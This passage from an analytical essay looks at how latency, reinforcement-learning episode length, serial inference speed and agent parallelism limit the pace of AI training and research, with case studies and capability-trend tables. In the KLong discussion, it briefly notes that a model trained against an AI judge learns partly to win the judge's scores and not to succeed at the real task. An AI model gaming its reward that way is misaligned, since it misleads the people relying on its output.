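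4 × number of layers × latency

For 100 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, that is 3.6 milliseconds.

Software can overlap much of the memory traffic and communication with the arithmetic, so the step takes roughly as long as the slowest of the three. If the slowest is memory or network traffic, more chips still help because they add memory and network connections, though utilisation falls. Once latency determines the step time, more chips don't help.

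### Limits for a three-month run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a training run could get if it had to finish in three months. They assumed 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for getting the best performance from a given amount of compute. Under this rule, bigger models need more data and therefore more steps, so each step has to be shorter to fit within the three months.

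Epoch AI's simplest calculation assumes batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and 9 microseconds of latency. Each step then takes 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. That is enough to train a model with 440 trillion parameters on 8.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, which takes about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. Under these assumptions, no number of chips could complete a larger run in three months, so Epoch AI calls this limit the "latency wall".

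Efficiency drops long before that. In their fuller simulation, utilisation on H100s fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once training runs reached about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI expected developers to reach this scale in around three years, based on a largest known run of about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and growth of four to five times a year. But at those rates, the 400-fold increase would take closer to four years.

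The table shows how far various changes would move the point where efficiency drops. All figures are for three-month runs of dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

| Change | Efficiency drops at (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None (H100s) | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| All latencies cut tenfold | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| The fast links within a machine extended to the whole cluster | 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
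| Both hardware changes | 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Batches grow by Zhang and colleagues' law | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Batches grow by a faster law from the AI company DeepSeek | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> |

Hardware would need to improve in several ways at once, and latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure since 2017. Bigger batches look more promising. The baseline assumes that batch size grows with only the sixth root of training compute. Zhang and Bergsma's groups found that it grows with the square root of data, which at 20 tokens per parameter means nearly the fourth root of compute, so the 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> figure is probably too low. If batches stop growing at around 17 million tokens, as Merrill and colleagues' plateau suggests, there is much less room to raise that figure.

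Developers could also build models with fewer, wider layers, which would shorten the chain of dependent calculations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would reduce performance. Training on fewer tokens per parameter would also shorten the chain, but would use compute less efficiently.

Doubling a training run from three months to six would quadruple the compute it could use before hitting the latency wall. The run could take twice as many optimiser steps, and so train a model twice the size on twice the data. Doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers would quadruple the limit for the same reason, so modest errors in these assumptions can change the estimated limit by a factor of ten or more.

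Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* lists the latency wall as one of four possible constraints, alongside electricity, chip manufacturing and data. It found that training runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Runs of that size are a hundred times smaller than the latency wall but above the baseline for efficient training, so a forecast that assumes constant utilisation may underestimate the chips or time they need.

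### How short could the invented run become?

If the developer of the 54-day run kept the 16-million-token batches but could add any number of H100s, the largest efficient cluster for a model of this size and depth would have about 310,000 chips, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula. That is 16 times as many as before, and the run would take 3.4 days.

Beyond that size, the chips spend more and more time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that utilisation might fall with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. On 1.5 million H100s, the equivalent of the largest known data centre, the run would then take 25 to 28 hours, compared with 17 hours at constant utilisation.

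With unlimited chips, only latency would limit the run's speed. Its 937,500 steps, at 3.6 milliseconds each, would take 56 minutes. This is only a mathematical limit, because doing the arithmetic for one step in 3.6 milliseconds would require 11 million H100s, even at peak speed.

Bigger batches would lower the limit further. If the critical batch size is 16 million tokens, as in the earlier table, the minimum is 28 minutes. If it is 180 million, as the extrapolation from Zhang and colleagues' law suggests, the minimum is under 5 minutes.

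Hardware failures, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left out of their model, would prevent the developer from reaching these times. At the rate Salpekar and colleagues estimated, a failure would occur about every 6 minutes on 310,000 chips, so the run would hardly advance with ordinary restarts. Even with Salpekar and colleagues' faster recovery method, the 3.4-day run would take about a week.

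## Environment interactions in reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the text exists before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks, so the length of a run also depends on how long the attempts take. Training repeats a loop:

1. The model acts, for example by moving a game character or running a command on a computer.
2. The environment returns a result, such as the new state of the game or the command's output. The model keeps interacting until the attempt ends. Researchers call a whole attempt an episode.
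3. A scoring procedure gives the episode a reward.
4. The training software updates the parameters to make the actions in well-rewarded episodes more likely. The updated model then begins new episodes.

Many copies of the model can work on different episodes at once. In the simplest arrangement, synchronous training, the software waits for all of them to finish before each update, and new episodes wait for the updated model. With unlimited hardware, the shortest possible run is therefore:

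training time = number of updates × (longest episode + time per update)

### OpenAI Five

In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat the world champions. OpenAI (2019) reported in its announcement of the win that the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself in ten months, an average of 250 years a day. Ten full months at that rate would come to about 75,000 years. But *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper, counts only 180 days of actual training, because the team sometimes had to restart or go back to an earlier version. At 250 years a day, 180 days comes to 45,000 years.

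OpenAI ran the games at about half their normal speed, because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. At that speed, playing 250 years a day takes roughly 180,000 simultaneous games. Simulated years therefore measure throughput, and a developer with twice as many machines could report 90,000 years from the same 180 days.

OpenAI processed a batch about every two seconds. A game could take up to two hours to run, so waiting for whole games played with the latest parameters would have limited OpenAI to one update every two hours, or 2,160 in 180 days. The machines running the games sent their data after every 34 seconds of play, which was about once a minute because the games ran at half speed. Most of these fragments ended long before anyone won, so OpenAI also rewarded events within the game, such as collecting resources, and trained the model to estimate how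 well a game was going.

Early in the project, the machines had sent only complete games. By the time the data arrived, it was several hours old and the model had changed thousands of times, so updates based on it were often useless or harmful. In later experiments, even data a few minutes too old slowed learning significantly. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times sometimes prevented the model from learning to play competently.

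Berner and colleagues spent much of the ten months working out how to train the system. They made more than twenty major changes to the model, the training setup or the game, each time adapting the existing model instead of starting again. When they later trained a new model from scratch with the final design, it took two months and a fifth of the original compute, and the new model beat the old one in over 98% of games. They estimated that training it with a batch one-eighth the size would have taken at least five months.

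### Why language-model agents take longer

A language model that fixes software spends part of each episode generating tokens and part waiting for its tools. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2025) timed the training of an 8-billion-parameter coding agent on 32 chips. Each training step took 366 seconds on average, of which generating tokens took 54%, updating the parameters 23%, and starting the environments 15%. By Amdahl's law, even instant token generation would make each step only 2.2 times faster. When some environments failed, the average rose to 513 seconds. In production, such failures occurred about once every ten steps.

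The environment's share of training time depends on the tools. *AutoForge* (2025) reports that in its experiments with simulated tools, the environment took only about a sixth as long as the model's writing and updates. Real tools can be much slower, especially if the agent's task is to train another model.

Episodes also vary widely in length. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that about one response in a hundred was more than ten times as long as the median. In synchronous training, most of the chips sit idle while these few responses finish. Adding chips doesn't help, because writing a response is serial inference.

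Suppose a developer needs 1,000 sequential updates and each episode takes an hour. Ignoring the time taken by the updates themselves, the run takes at least 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. With ten-hour episodes, it takes at least 417 days. Running a million copies of the model would supply more episodes for each update but wouldn't make the updates happen sooner. Larger batches might reduce the number of updates needed, with the same diminishing returns as in pretraining.

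The slowest episodes affect the length of a run more than typical ones do. If most episodes take an hour but one in a hundred takes ten hours, a batch of 128 has a 72% chance of including at least one ten-hour episode. The run would then take over ten months.

### Updating without waiting

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the software updates the model as soon as enough episodes have finished, while the rest continue. The late episodes come from an older version of the model, and their lag is the number of updates made since that version. If the developer accepts a lag of up to eight, nine updates can take place in the time of one episode. The table applies this to the illustrative run of 1,000 updates, again with unlimited hardware.

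| Episode length | No lag | Lag of 4 | Lag of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42 days | 8 days | 5 days |
| 10 hours | 417 days | 83 days | 46 days |
| 30 days | 82 years | 16 years | 9 years |

Measured gains are smaller, because they come mostly from using idle chips. Gao and colleagues cut the time per update by a factor of 2.05 compared with synchronous training, and by 1.31 compared with an earlier asynchronous system. DORA processed data up to 2.12 times as fast as synchronous training on public benchmarks. In production, on thousands of chips, it sped up episode generation by up to 6.2 times. Generation normally takes 50–80% of the loop's time, so a 6.2-fold speedup would make the whole loop about 1.7 to 3 times faster if everything else stayed the same.

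Old data can also make training collapse. GRPO, a popular method, compares several attempts at each task, so even an asynchronous system has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. In an experiment in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates. The paper's own method uses one attempt per task and ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it. It ran stably for about 1,000 updates, and developers used it to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Its main drawback is that it needs a second model to predict rewards, which requires its own memory and training.

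In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did not need the second model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four, and a 30-billion-parameter model for 1,450 updates at a lag of about eight. Their method discards a whole episode if the model has drifted too far from the version that produced it. Without this filter, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. When they filtered individual tokens instead, training collapsed near update 1,200, slightly later than Hou and colleagues' runs ended. The two methods differ in other ways, but a run of a few hundred updates is too short to show that a method is stable.

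Long episodes may tolerate less lag. In the *FlashREINFORCE* analysis, the upper bound on the error from old data grows with the square of the drift summed over the episode, so at the same drift per token, an episode ten times as long has a bound a hundred times as high. The actual error could be much smaller. Still, most of the experiments used maths problems, so they don't show that a ten-hour episode can safely be eight updates old.

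Some systems limit how much old data they use. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) describes one that moves on when 95% of a batch is complete and uses the remaining episodes up to five updates later, with no observed loss of performance. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) instead changes the learning method to evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and combine the changes that score well. They can apply a late result directly to the current model.

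### Partial episodes and shorter tasks

Developers can also pause a long episode and resume it after the next update. *AgentMath* (2025) reports a speed-up of 2.2 to 2.5 times from splitting episodes into segments with limits on tokens and tool use. *Iris* (2026) describes a search agent trained in a similar way, which required starting about twice as many episodes as each update needs. When an episode resumes after an update, the new model must reprocess all the text so far, and the finished episode combines the output of several models. DORA avoids both problems by finishing each episode with the model version that started it, but this requires keeping several versions running at once. Discarding the slowest episodes takes fewer resources, but it removes many of the long chains of reasoning that are most useful for training.

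Pausing an episode doesn't produce its final score any sooner, so developers who want earlier feedback need to score part of the work, as OpenAI did with Dota, or set a shorter time limit. *KLong* (2026) describes tasks that can take more than 12 hours, which its developers considered too long for ordinary reinforcement learning. They split each episode into overlapping pieces, used another model as a judge, and raised the time limit in stages. The model then learns partly to get high scores from the judge, which may not make the finished project succeed. Time limits can also hide progress, because an almost complete attempt and a hopeless one may receive the same failing score when time runs out (*QwenGyre*, 2026).

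*Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent that starts training with a few tool uses and works up to 75 turns. Early in training, the agent often strays from the right line of research and wastes any further turns, so cutting them sacrifices little. In the earlier illustration, if one-hour episodes were enough for the first 500 updates and only the last 500 needed ten hours, the minimum training time would fall from 417 days to 229.

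Developers can sometimes save time by shrinking the task. Training an agent to do machine-learning engineering is slow because the agent's code has to train models. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of such code took nearly 200 seconds on average, and that earlier work often allowed 24 hours for a whole task. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues created artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 training examples, which cut the time per run to under 15 seconds, more than 13 times faster.

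The skills carried over to full-size tasks. On a set of real machine-learning competitions, the agents won medals 20–67% more often than agents trained only to imitate good solutions. But the researchers didn't compare them with agents that had practised on full-size tasks, which would have been too slow to train, so nobody knows how much performance the agents lost by practising on small ones. Agents presumably learn little from tiny datasets about problems that appear only at scale, such as running out of memory.

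### Should longer tasks slow AI progress?

These delays led some people to expect AI progress to slow as models moved on to longer tasks. Toby Ord quantified one version of this argument in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model can learn roughly three bits per token. In reinforcement learning, an episode that either succeeds or fails provides at most one bit, and it provides that much only if the model had an even chance of success. An episode of a million tokens therefore provides at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord also cites the writer Steve Newman, who argues that training on month-long projects would be slow because the model would learn only one bit per month.

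Reinforcement learning on month-long projects provides little information per token and requires a long wait before each update. The lack of information is mainly a problem of cost, since a thousand copies of a model working on such projects could provide up to a thousand bits a month. Extra copies can't shorten the wait, but a project that would take a person a month may take a model much less time.

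Ord also cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial scores can provide more than one bit, and that knowing whether a task succeeded may be far more useful than predicting the next word of a careless internet comment. Ord's best guess was that reinforcement learning would continue to produce strong gains in the areas developers trained on, but less of the broad improvement that came from pretraining.

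By spring 2026 the slowdown had not appeared. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, the podcaster Patel (2026) asked why progress had stayed fast and perhaps even sped up. Patel added that developers had already increased the compute for reinforcement learning by many factors of ten and couldn't immediately do so again, which was another reason to have expected a slowdown.

In a May 2026 essay, *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke offered three possible answers. Developers may be getting far more from their existing chips, often just by fixing mistakes in the training code. People may also be poor judges of progress once models are about as intelligent as they are, so a slowdown could have gone unnoticed. Finally, much of a model's usefulness may come from traits such as persistence and familiarity with tools, which developers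 can improve without enormous amounts of compute.

The suggestion that people missed a slowdown is the least convincing, because Goedecke's own evidence of acceleration is METR's time-horizon results, which depend on whether models complete tasks and not on how clever they seem. The point about persistence is stronger, because a model that learns to check its work and keep going on one-hour tasks can do the same on a ten-hour task. If most of the skill transfers, developers need relatively few updates on the longest tasks, and the 14-month calculation applies to only a small part of training.

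Patel's point about compute is harder to dismiss. Reinforcement learning started from a small share of total compute, so developers could increase it very quickly for a while. That may have caused some of the acceleration, in which case the boost should fade as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share. But the supply of chips would cause this slowdown, which could happen even if tasks stopped getting longer.

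### Experience that cannot be sped up

OpenAI noted in 2019 that the huge amount of experience its method needed could be impractical outside a game or simulation. Simulations can help with some physical tasks. OpenAI had already trained a robotic hand entirely in simulation to turn a block, and the skill worked on the real hand. But this requires a good simulator, and people are particularly hard to simulate.

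For that reason, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its model partly on how real users respond to it. Simulated users would introduce their own errors. The company can produce a new checkpoint every five hours, so 1,000 checkpoints in a row would take 208 days. If the reward instead depended on whether customers renewed a one-year contract, 1,000 updates would take 1,000 years with no lag and 111 years with a lag of eight updates. A developer would have to use an earlier sign of satisfaction, such as whether customers keep the model's work, even though this would sometimes reward the wrong thing.

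Laboratory experiments have the same problem when cells have to grow or materials have to age. If an experiment takes two weeks, a laboratory can run 26 rounds a year, one after another. A thousand robots could test many more ideas in each round, but they couldn't make the cells grow faster. A forecast therefore depends heavily on how many rounds the model needs. A model that has already learned most of what it needs from papers, old data and simulations might need only ten rounds, which would take 20 weeks, whereas 1,000 rounds would take about 38 years.

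## Serial inference and the speed of agents

Slow episodes hold up the people who use agents as well as the developers who train them. An agent has to write its tokens, and do much of its work with tools, in order, so one chain of work has a minimum duration:

minimum duration = tokens in the chain ÷ tokens per second + tool time

Work adds to the elapsed time only if other work has to wait for it. If an agent can keep reasoning while its tests run, the shorter of the two adds nothing to the total. An agent that writes 360,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second spends an hour writing. If it also has to stop for tests that take an hour in total, it needs at least two hours.

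### How fast frontier models write

Claude Fable 5.2 writes 103 tokens a second at its highest effort setting and takes 232 seconds to begin its answer, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Nearly all of that wait is presumably reasoning, which comes to about 24,000 tokens at that speed.

The table shows how long several models would take to write a chain of 100,000 tokens. The speeds for Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from two news articles, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*, and the speed for Fable 5.1 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. The figure of 750 tokens a second is a chip maker's own, from Er (2026), *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*. The fast-mode figure assumes that Anthropic's advertised maximum speedup of 2.5 times applies to the measured 103 tokens a second.

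| Model | Tokens per second | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 32 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2 | 27 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 21 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 103 | 16 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to 258 | 6.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 2.2 minutes |

These speeds are approximate. In outside measurements, Fable 5.2 was 66% faster than Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had advertised an improvement of up to 30%, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Such measurements depend partly on how busy a company's machines are, which may explain the gap.

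A model that writes quickly can still take a long time to finish a task if it writes many tokens. On Artificial Analysis' tests, Fable 5.2 at its highest setting needs 44.1 minutes of inference per task, against a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models. It writes 275 million tokens across all the tests, nearly four times the median of 73 million.

Developers can therefore save time by making the chain shorter. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in simulations of computer use, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol. OpenAI improved the software around the model at the same time, so the model and the software both contributed to speeding up customers' tasks.

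### Why speed costs more

To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes far longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on a machine with eight H100s. Together the chips can read about 26.8 trillion bytes a second, so reading every parameter once takes 3.7 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about a hundredth of a millisecond.

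The machine can make better use of each pass by writing one token for each of many conversations at once, which engineers call batching. But it also has to read a saved record of each conversation, so every added conversation makes the pass take longer. The table assumes that each record takes up a gigabyte and that the machine costs $24 an hour. The table leaves out the time the chips need to exchange results.

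| Conversations at once | Tokens per second in each | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 265 | 265 | $25.10 |
| 20 | 223 | 4,470 | $1.49 |
| 100 | 134 | 13,400 | $0.50 |
| 300 | 67 | 20,100 | $0.33 |

Cutting the number of simultaneous conversations from 300 to 100 doubles the speed of each and raises the cost per token by 50%. Cutting it from 20 to one increases speed by only 20% and makes each token 17 times as expensive.

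Companies sell this trade-off to their customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $40 per million output tokens at normal speed and $80 in fast mode. For the agent that writes 360,000 tokens, fast mode could cut an hour of writing to about 24 minutes and would add $14.40, or $24 for each hour saved. These figures exclude the cost of the text the agent reads, which can be substantial. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Fable 5.2 read about 100 tokens for every one it wrote, although rereading stored text is much cheaper.

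Speculative decoding gets more out of each pass in a different way. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking can happen in parallel because the draft already exists, just as text does in pretraining. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. If the draft has four tokens and each has an 80% chance of passing, the average pass produces

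(1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens

instead of one. Drafting takes some time too, so the real gain is smaller, and it shrinks further when the text is hard to predict or the machine is already busy with a large batch. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes with an optional module for this, which increases its size from 1.6 to 1.7 trillion parameters.

Special chips reduce the reading time itself. Cerebras, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, builds very large chips that hold memory next to the arithmetic units. But ordinary AI chips can also be made to run much faster. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, advertises a mode on Nvidia's Blackwell chips that generates tokens up to eight times as fast as Astra's standard mode. At that speed, the two-hour agent would finish its writing in 7.5 minutes, but the tests would still take an hour, so the whole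 task would finish 1.8 times as fast.

### Faster copies, more copies and more tokens

"More AI" can mean that each copy of a model works faster, that more copies work at once, or that the copies write more tokens in total. The table shows the effect of a fourfold increase of each kind when the two-hour agent is looking for a fault in a large program.

| Change | Total tokens | Time | When it helps |
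|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360,000 | 2 hours | |
| One agent writes four times as fast | 360,000 | 1 hour 15 minutes | Whenever writing takes much of the time |
| Four agents search a quarter of the program each | 360,000 | 30 minutes | When the parts are independent |
| Four agents each search the whole program | 1.44 million | 2 hours | When a single agent often misses the fault |
| One agent reasons four times as long | 1.44 million | 5 hours | When the fault takes long reasoning to find |

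If each test depends on the result of the previous one, dividing the search for a fault among four agents saves no time. Four separate attempts may still be worthwhile. If one agent has a 30% chance of finding the fault, the chance that at least one of four independent agents finds it is 76%. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, though, so the true figure would be lower.

The copies' findings also have to be combined. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies that each do part of a job. The model's context window holds a million tokens, so a thousand reports of a thousand tokens each would fill it.

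### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. This comes to at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of one agent running day and night. The true total is probably lower because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through.

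The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes. If all of these came from the group of 10,000, each agent wrote an average of 13 million tokens, or 41 a second over the 88 hours. OpenAI has not published the speed of the internal model. If the model generated 100 tokens a second, the average agent spent about 41% of the time writing and the rest using tools, reading, waiting or not yet running.

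At the same speed, a single agent would need 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. It could write only about 32 million in 88 hours, so no chain of reasoning in the search could have been longer than that. The problem therefore suited parallel work far better than its reputation might suggest. But 20,000 agents would not necessarily have finished in 44 hours, because the agents also had to learn from one another. They sent 2.7 million messages, about one per agent every 20 minutes.

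Agent-hours and elapsed time are only loosely related, as work on an easier problem shows. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and found that these can break down even without an outside force. This work used at most 5,000 agent-hours, about 1/176 of the maximum for Navier–Stokes, but took more than half as long.

The cost depends more on tokens than on hours. OpenAI's executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour. Two months later, the same number of tokens as in the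 Navier–Stokes share would have cost $5.2 million from GPT-6.2 Astra, at the $40 per million given in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Falling prices let a developer run more copies for the same money but don't make each copy faster.

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so the run's 880,000 hours would be 440 years of human work, not a hundred, if an agent did exactly as much in an hour as a mathematician. There is no reason to think it does, because many of the agents tried approaches that failed, and copies of one model are likely to repeat one another's ideas. The agents also had only 88 hours in which to build each idea on the last, while a mathematician working for a hundred years would have far longer. On the other hand, the question had been open for about 90 years, and mathematicians had surely spent more than 440 working years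 on it. For this problem, an hour of the agents' time may have been worth much more than an hour of a typical expert's.

The 88 hours also leave out a lot of preparation. OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August, four days before the search began, using methods and earlier models that took years to develop. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet that included decades of mathematics. During the search, OpenAI's staff chose which versions of the problem to assign, gave the agents the Euler result, switched them to a better version of the model, and passed useful ideas between groups. After the search, GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify.

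OpenAI started the search after hearing a rumour that others had solved two famous problems. The rumour turned out to be about unpublished work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who disputes the credit. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. The rumour alone may have saved time, because it suggested which problems were worth assigning 10,000 agents to.

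### Anthropic's enzyme search

Anthropic used about 950 agents for 21 hours to search DNA databases and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, which is used in gene editing. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or 2.3 years of one agent running continuously. A database search is easy to divide because one agent can examine a family of proteins without waiting for another agent's results. Adding agents should therefore shorten the search almost proportionally, until it takes only as long as the slowest single examination.

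The 21-hour search was a tiny part of the project. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) explains that the company formed the research group in spring 2026, built its own laboratory, and put one team in charge of everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. If the group began work in mid-April, the search took up about half a percent of the time before Anthropic announced the finding on 23 September. A second search could skip most of this preparation, so the 21 hours are a better estimate of how long the next search will take than of how long the first result took.

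After the search, Anthropic's experts still did not know what the enzyme system does, as Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*. To find out, people have to run slow laboratory experiments.

The agent-hours may also leave out human thinking. Anthropic describes its scientists' guidance as "high-level direction". Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, thought people had probably guided the search more than that. Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, but did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. If Mestre is right about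 the guidance, people spent uncounted time working out where to look.

### "Thirty times human speed"

Forecasters often describe AI labour as a number of human workers at some multiple of human speed. *AI 2027*, for instance, imagines a company whose 200,000 copies of a model are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, sped up 30 times.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same multiple for Fable 5.2. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the model's 103 tokens a second is about 4,600 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so the model is about 31 times as fast.

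Comparing the model's speed with human speech assumes that people think as fast as they speak. The model is only 19 times as fast as a person reading silently at about 240 words a minute, but 116 times as fast as someone typing 40 words a minute. None of these is clearly the right comparison, because people do much of their thinking without words, and for each token a model also does a great deal of calculation that never appears in the text.

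The calculation also assumes that a model and a person need the same number of words to solve a problem. But that number varies widely even among models, with a fourfold gap between Fable 5.2 and the median model. If a model writes 10,000 words of reasoning about something a person could think through in 1,000, its speed advantage falls from 31 times to about three.

Writing is also only part of most jobs. By Amdahl's law, if waiting for tests takes up half of a programmer's task, a model that does the rest 31 times as fast still finishes the whole task less than twice as fast. A model can work through the night, which helps with long tasks, but it may have to wait until morning for someone to approve the result.

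Comparing an AI's speed with a human's only makes sense when the AI's work is good enough. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 succeeded 41.3% of the time, so the comparison doesn't apply to the other projects.

These conversions give very different answers for the Navier–Stokes proof. The run lasted at most 100 agent-years, which is 440 working years if each agent-hour counts as one hour of human work. A person speaking 150 words a minute would need about 5,400 working years to say the run's 130 billion tokens aloud.

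It is safer to compare how long a person and a model take to complete the same task to the same standard. Time horizons don't allow this comparison because they measure only the person's time. Designing a protein that binds to a chosen target has typically taken engineers months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, and Anthropic gave its models sessions of 48 hours. If "months" means two, and one session covers one target, the models were about 30 times as fast. But Anthropic also gave them up to 12,500 H100-hours per session, enough to run about 260 chips throughout. Engineers with the same chips and design software might also have been much faster. Neither the model's writing speed nor the 48 hours measures how long the laboratory tests took.

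Even an accurate speed ratio for one task doesn't give the speed of a whole research programme. In *AI 2027*, AI coders working at 30 times human speed make algorithmic progress only about four times as fast, because the company has to wait for experiments and gets less and less from additional coding.

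## Measures of capability plotted against the calendar

Many forecasters plot a measure of what models can do against release dates, instead of counting operations, steps or tokens. They draw a line through the points and extend it to see when it reaches a given level. Three of these measures have a few years of data, and progress on all three has sped up.

| Measure | Earlier trend | Later trend | Break |
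|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | doubles every 7 months | doubles every 3.5 months | around 2024 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | rises 6 points a year | rises 14 points a year | September 2024 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | falls 0.022 a year | falls 0.156 a year | February 2026 |

### What "per year" assumes

Models improve because developers add chips, data, researchers and better methods, and not because time passes. A trend per year is therefore the product of two rates:

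gain per year = gain per tenfold increase in inputs × tenfold increases per year

Suppose an index rises 14 points a year while training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase corresponds to about 11.9 points. If growth in training compute fell to 3.2-fold, the rate Epoch AI expects once training runs stop getting longer, the index would rise only 11.7 points a year, a slowdown that a forecaster could not predict from the earlier data points.

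Fitting a straight line also assumes that every step on the scale is equal. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no capability measure has equal steps. If a model's chance of beating you on a maths test goes from 50% to 73% to 88%, the model has not gained two equal units of mathematical ability. The choice of scale can even create an acceleration. If a time horizon grows from one hour to two, four and eight hours, its growth speeds up when plotted in hours but is steady when plotted in doublings.

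### Time horizon

METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

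Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks. The 12 hours are human working time, and the model might finish a 12-hour task in twenty minutes.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that a later version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

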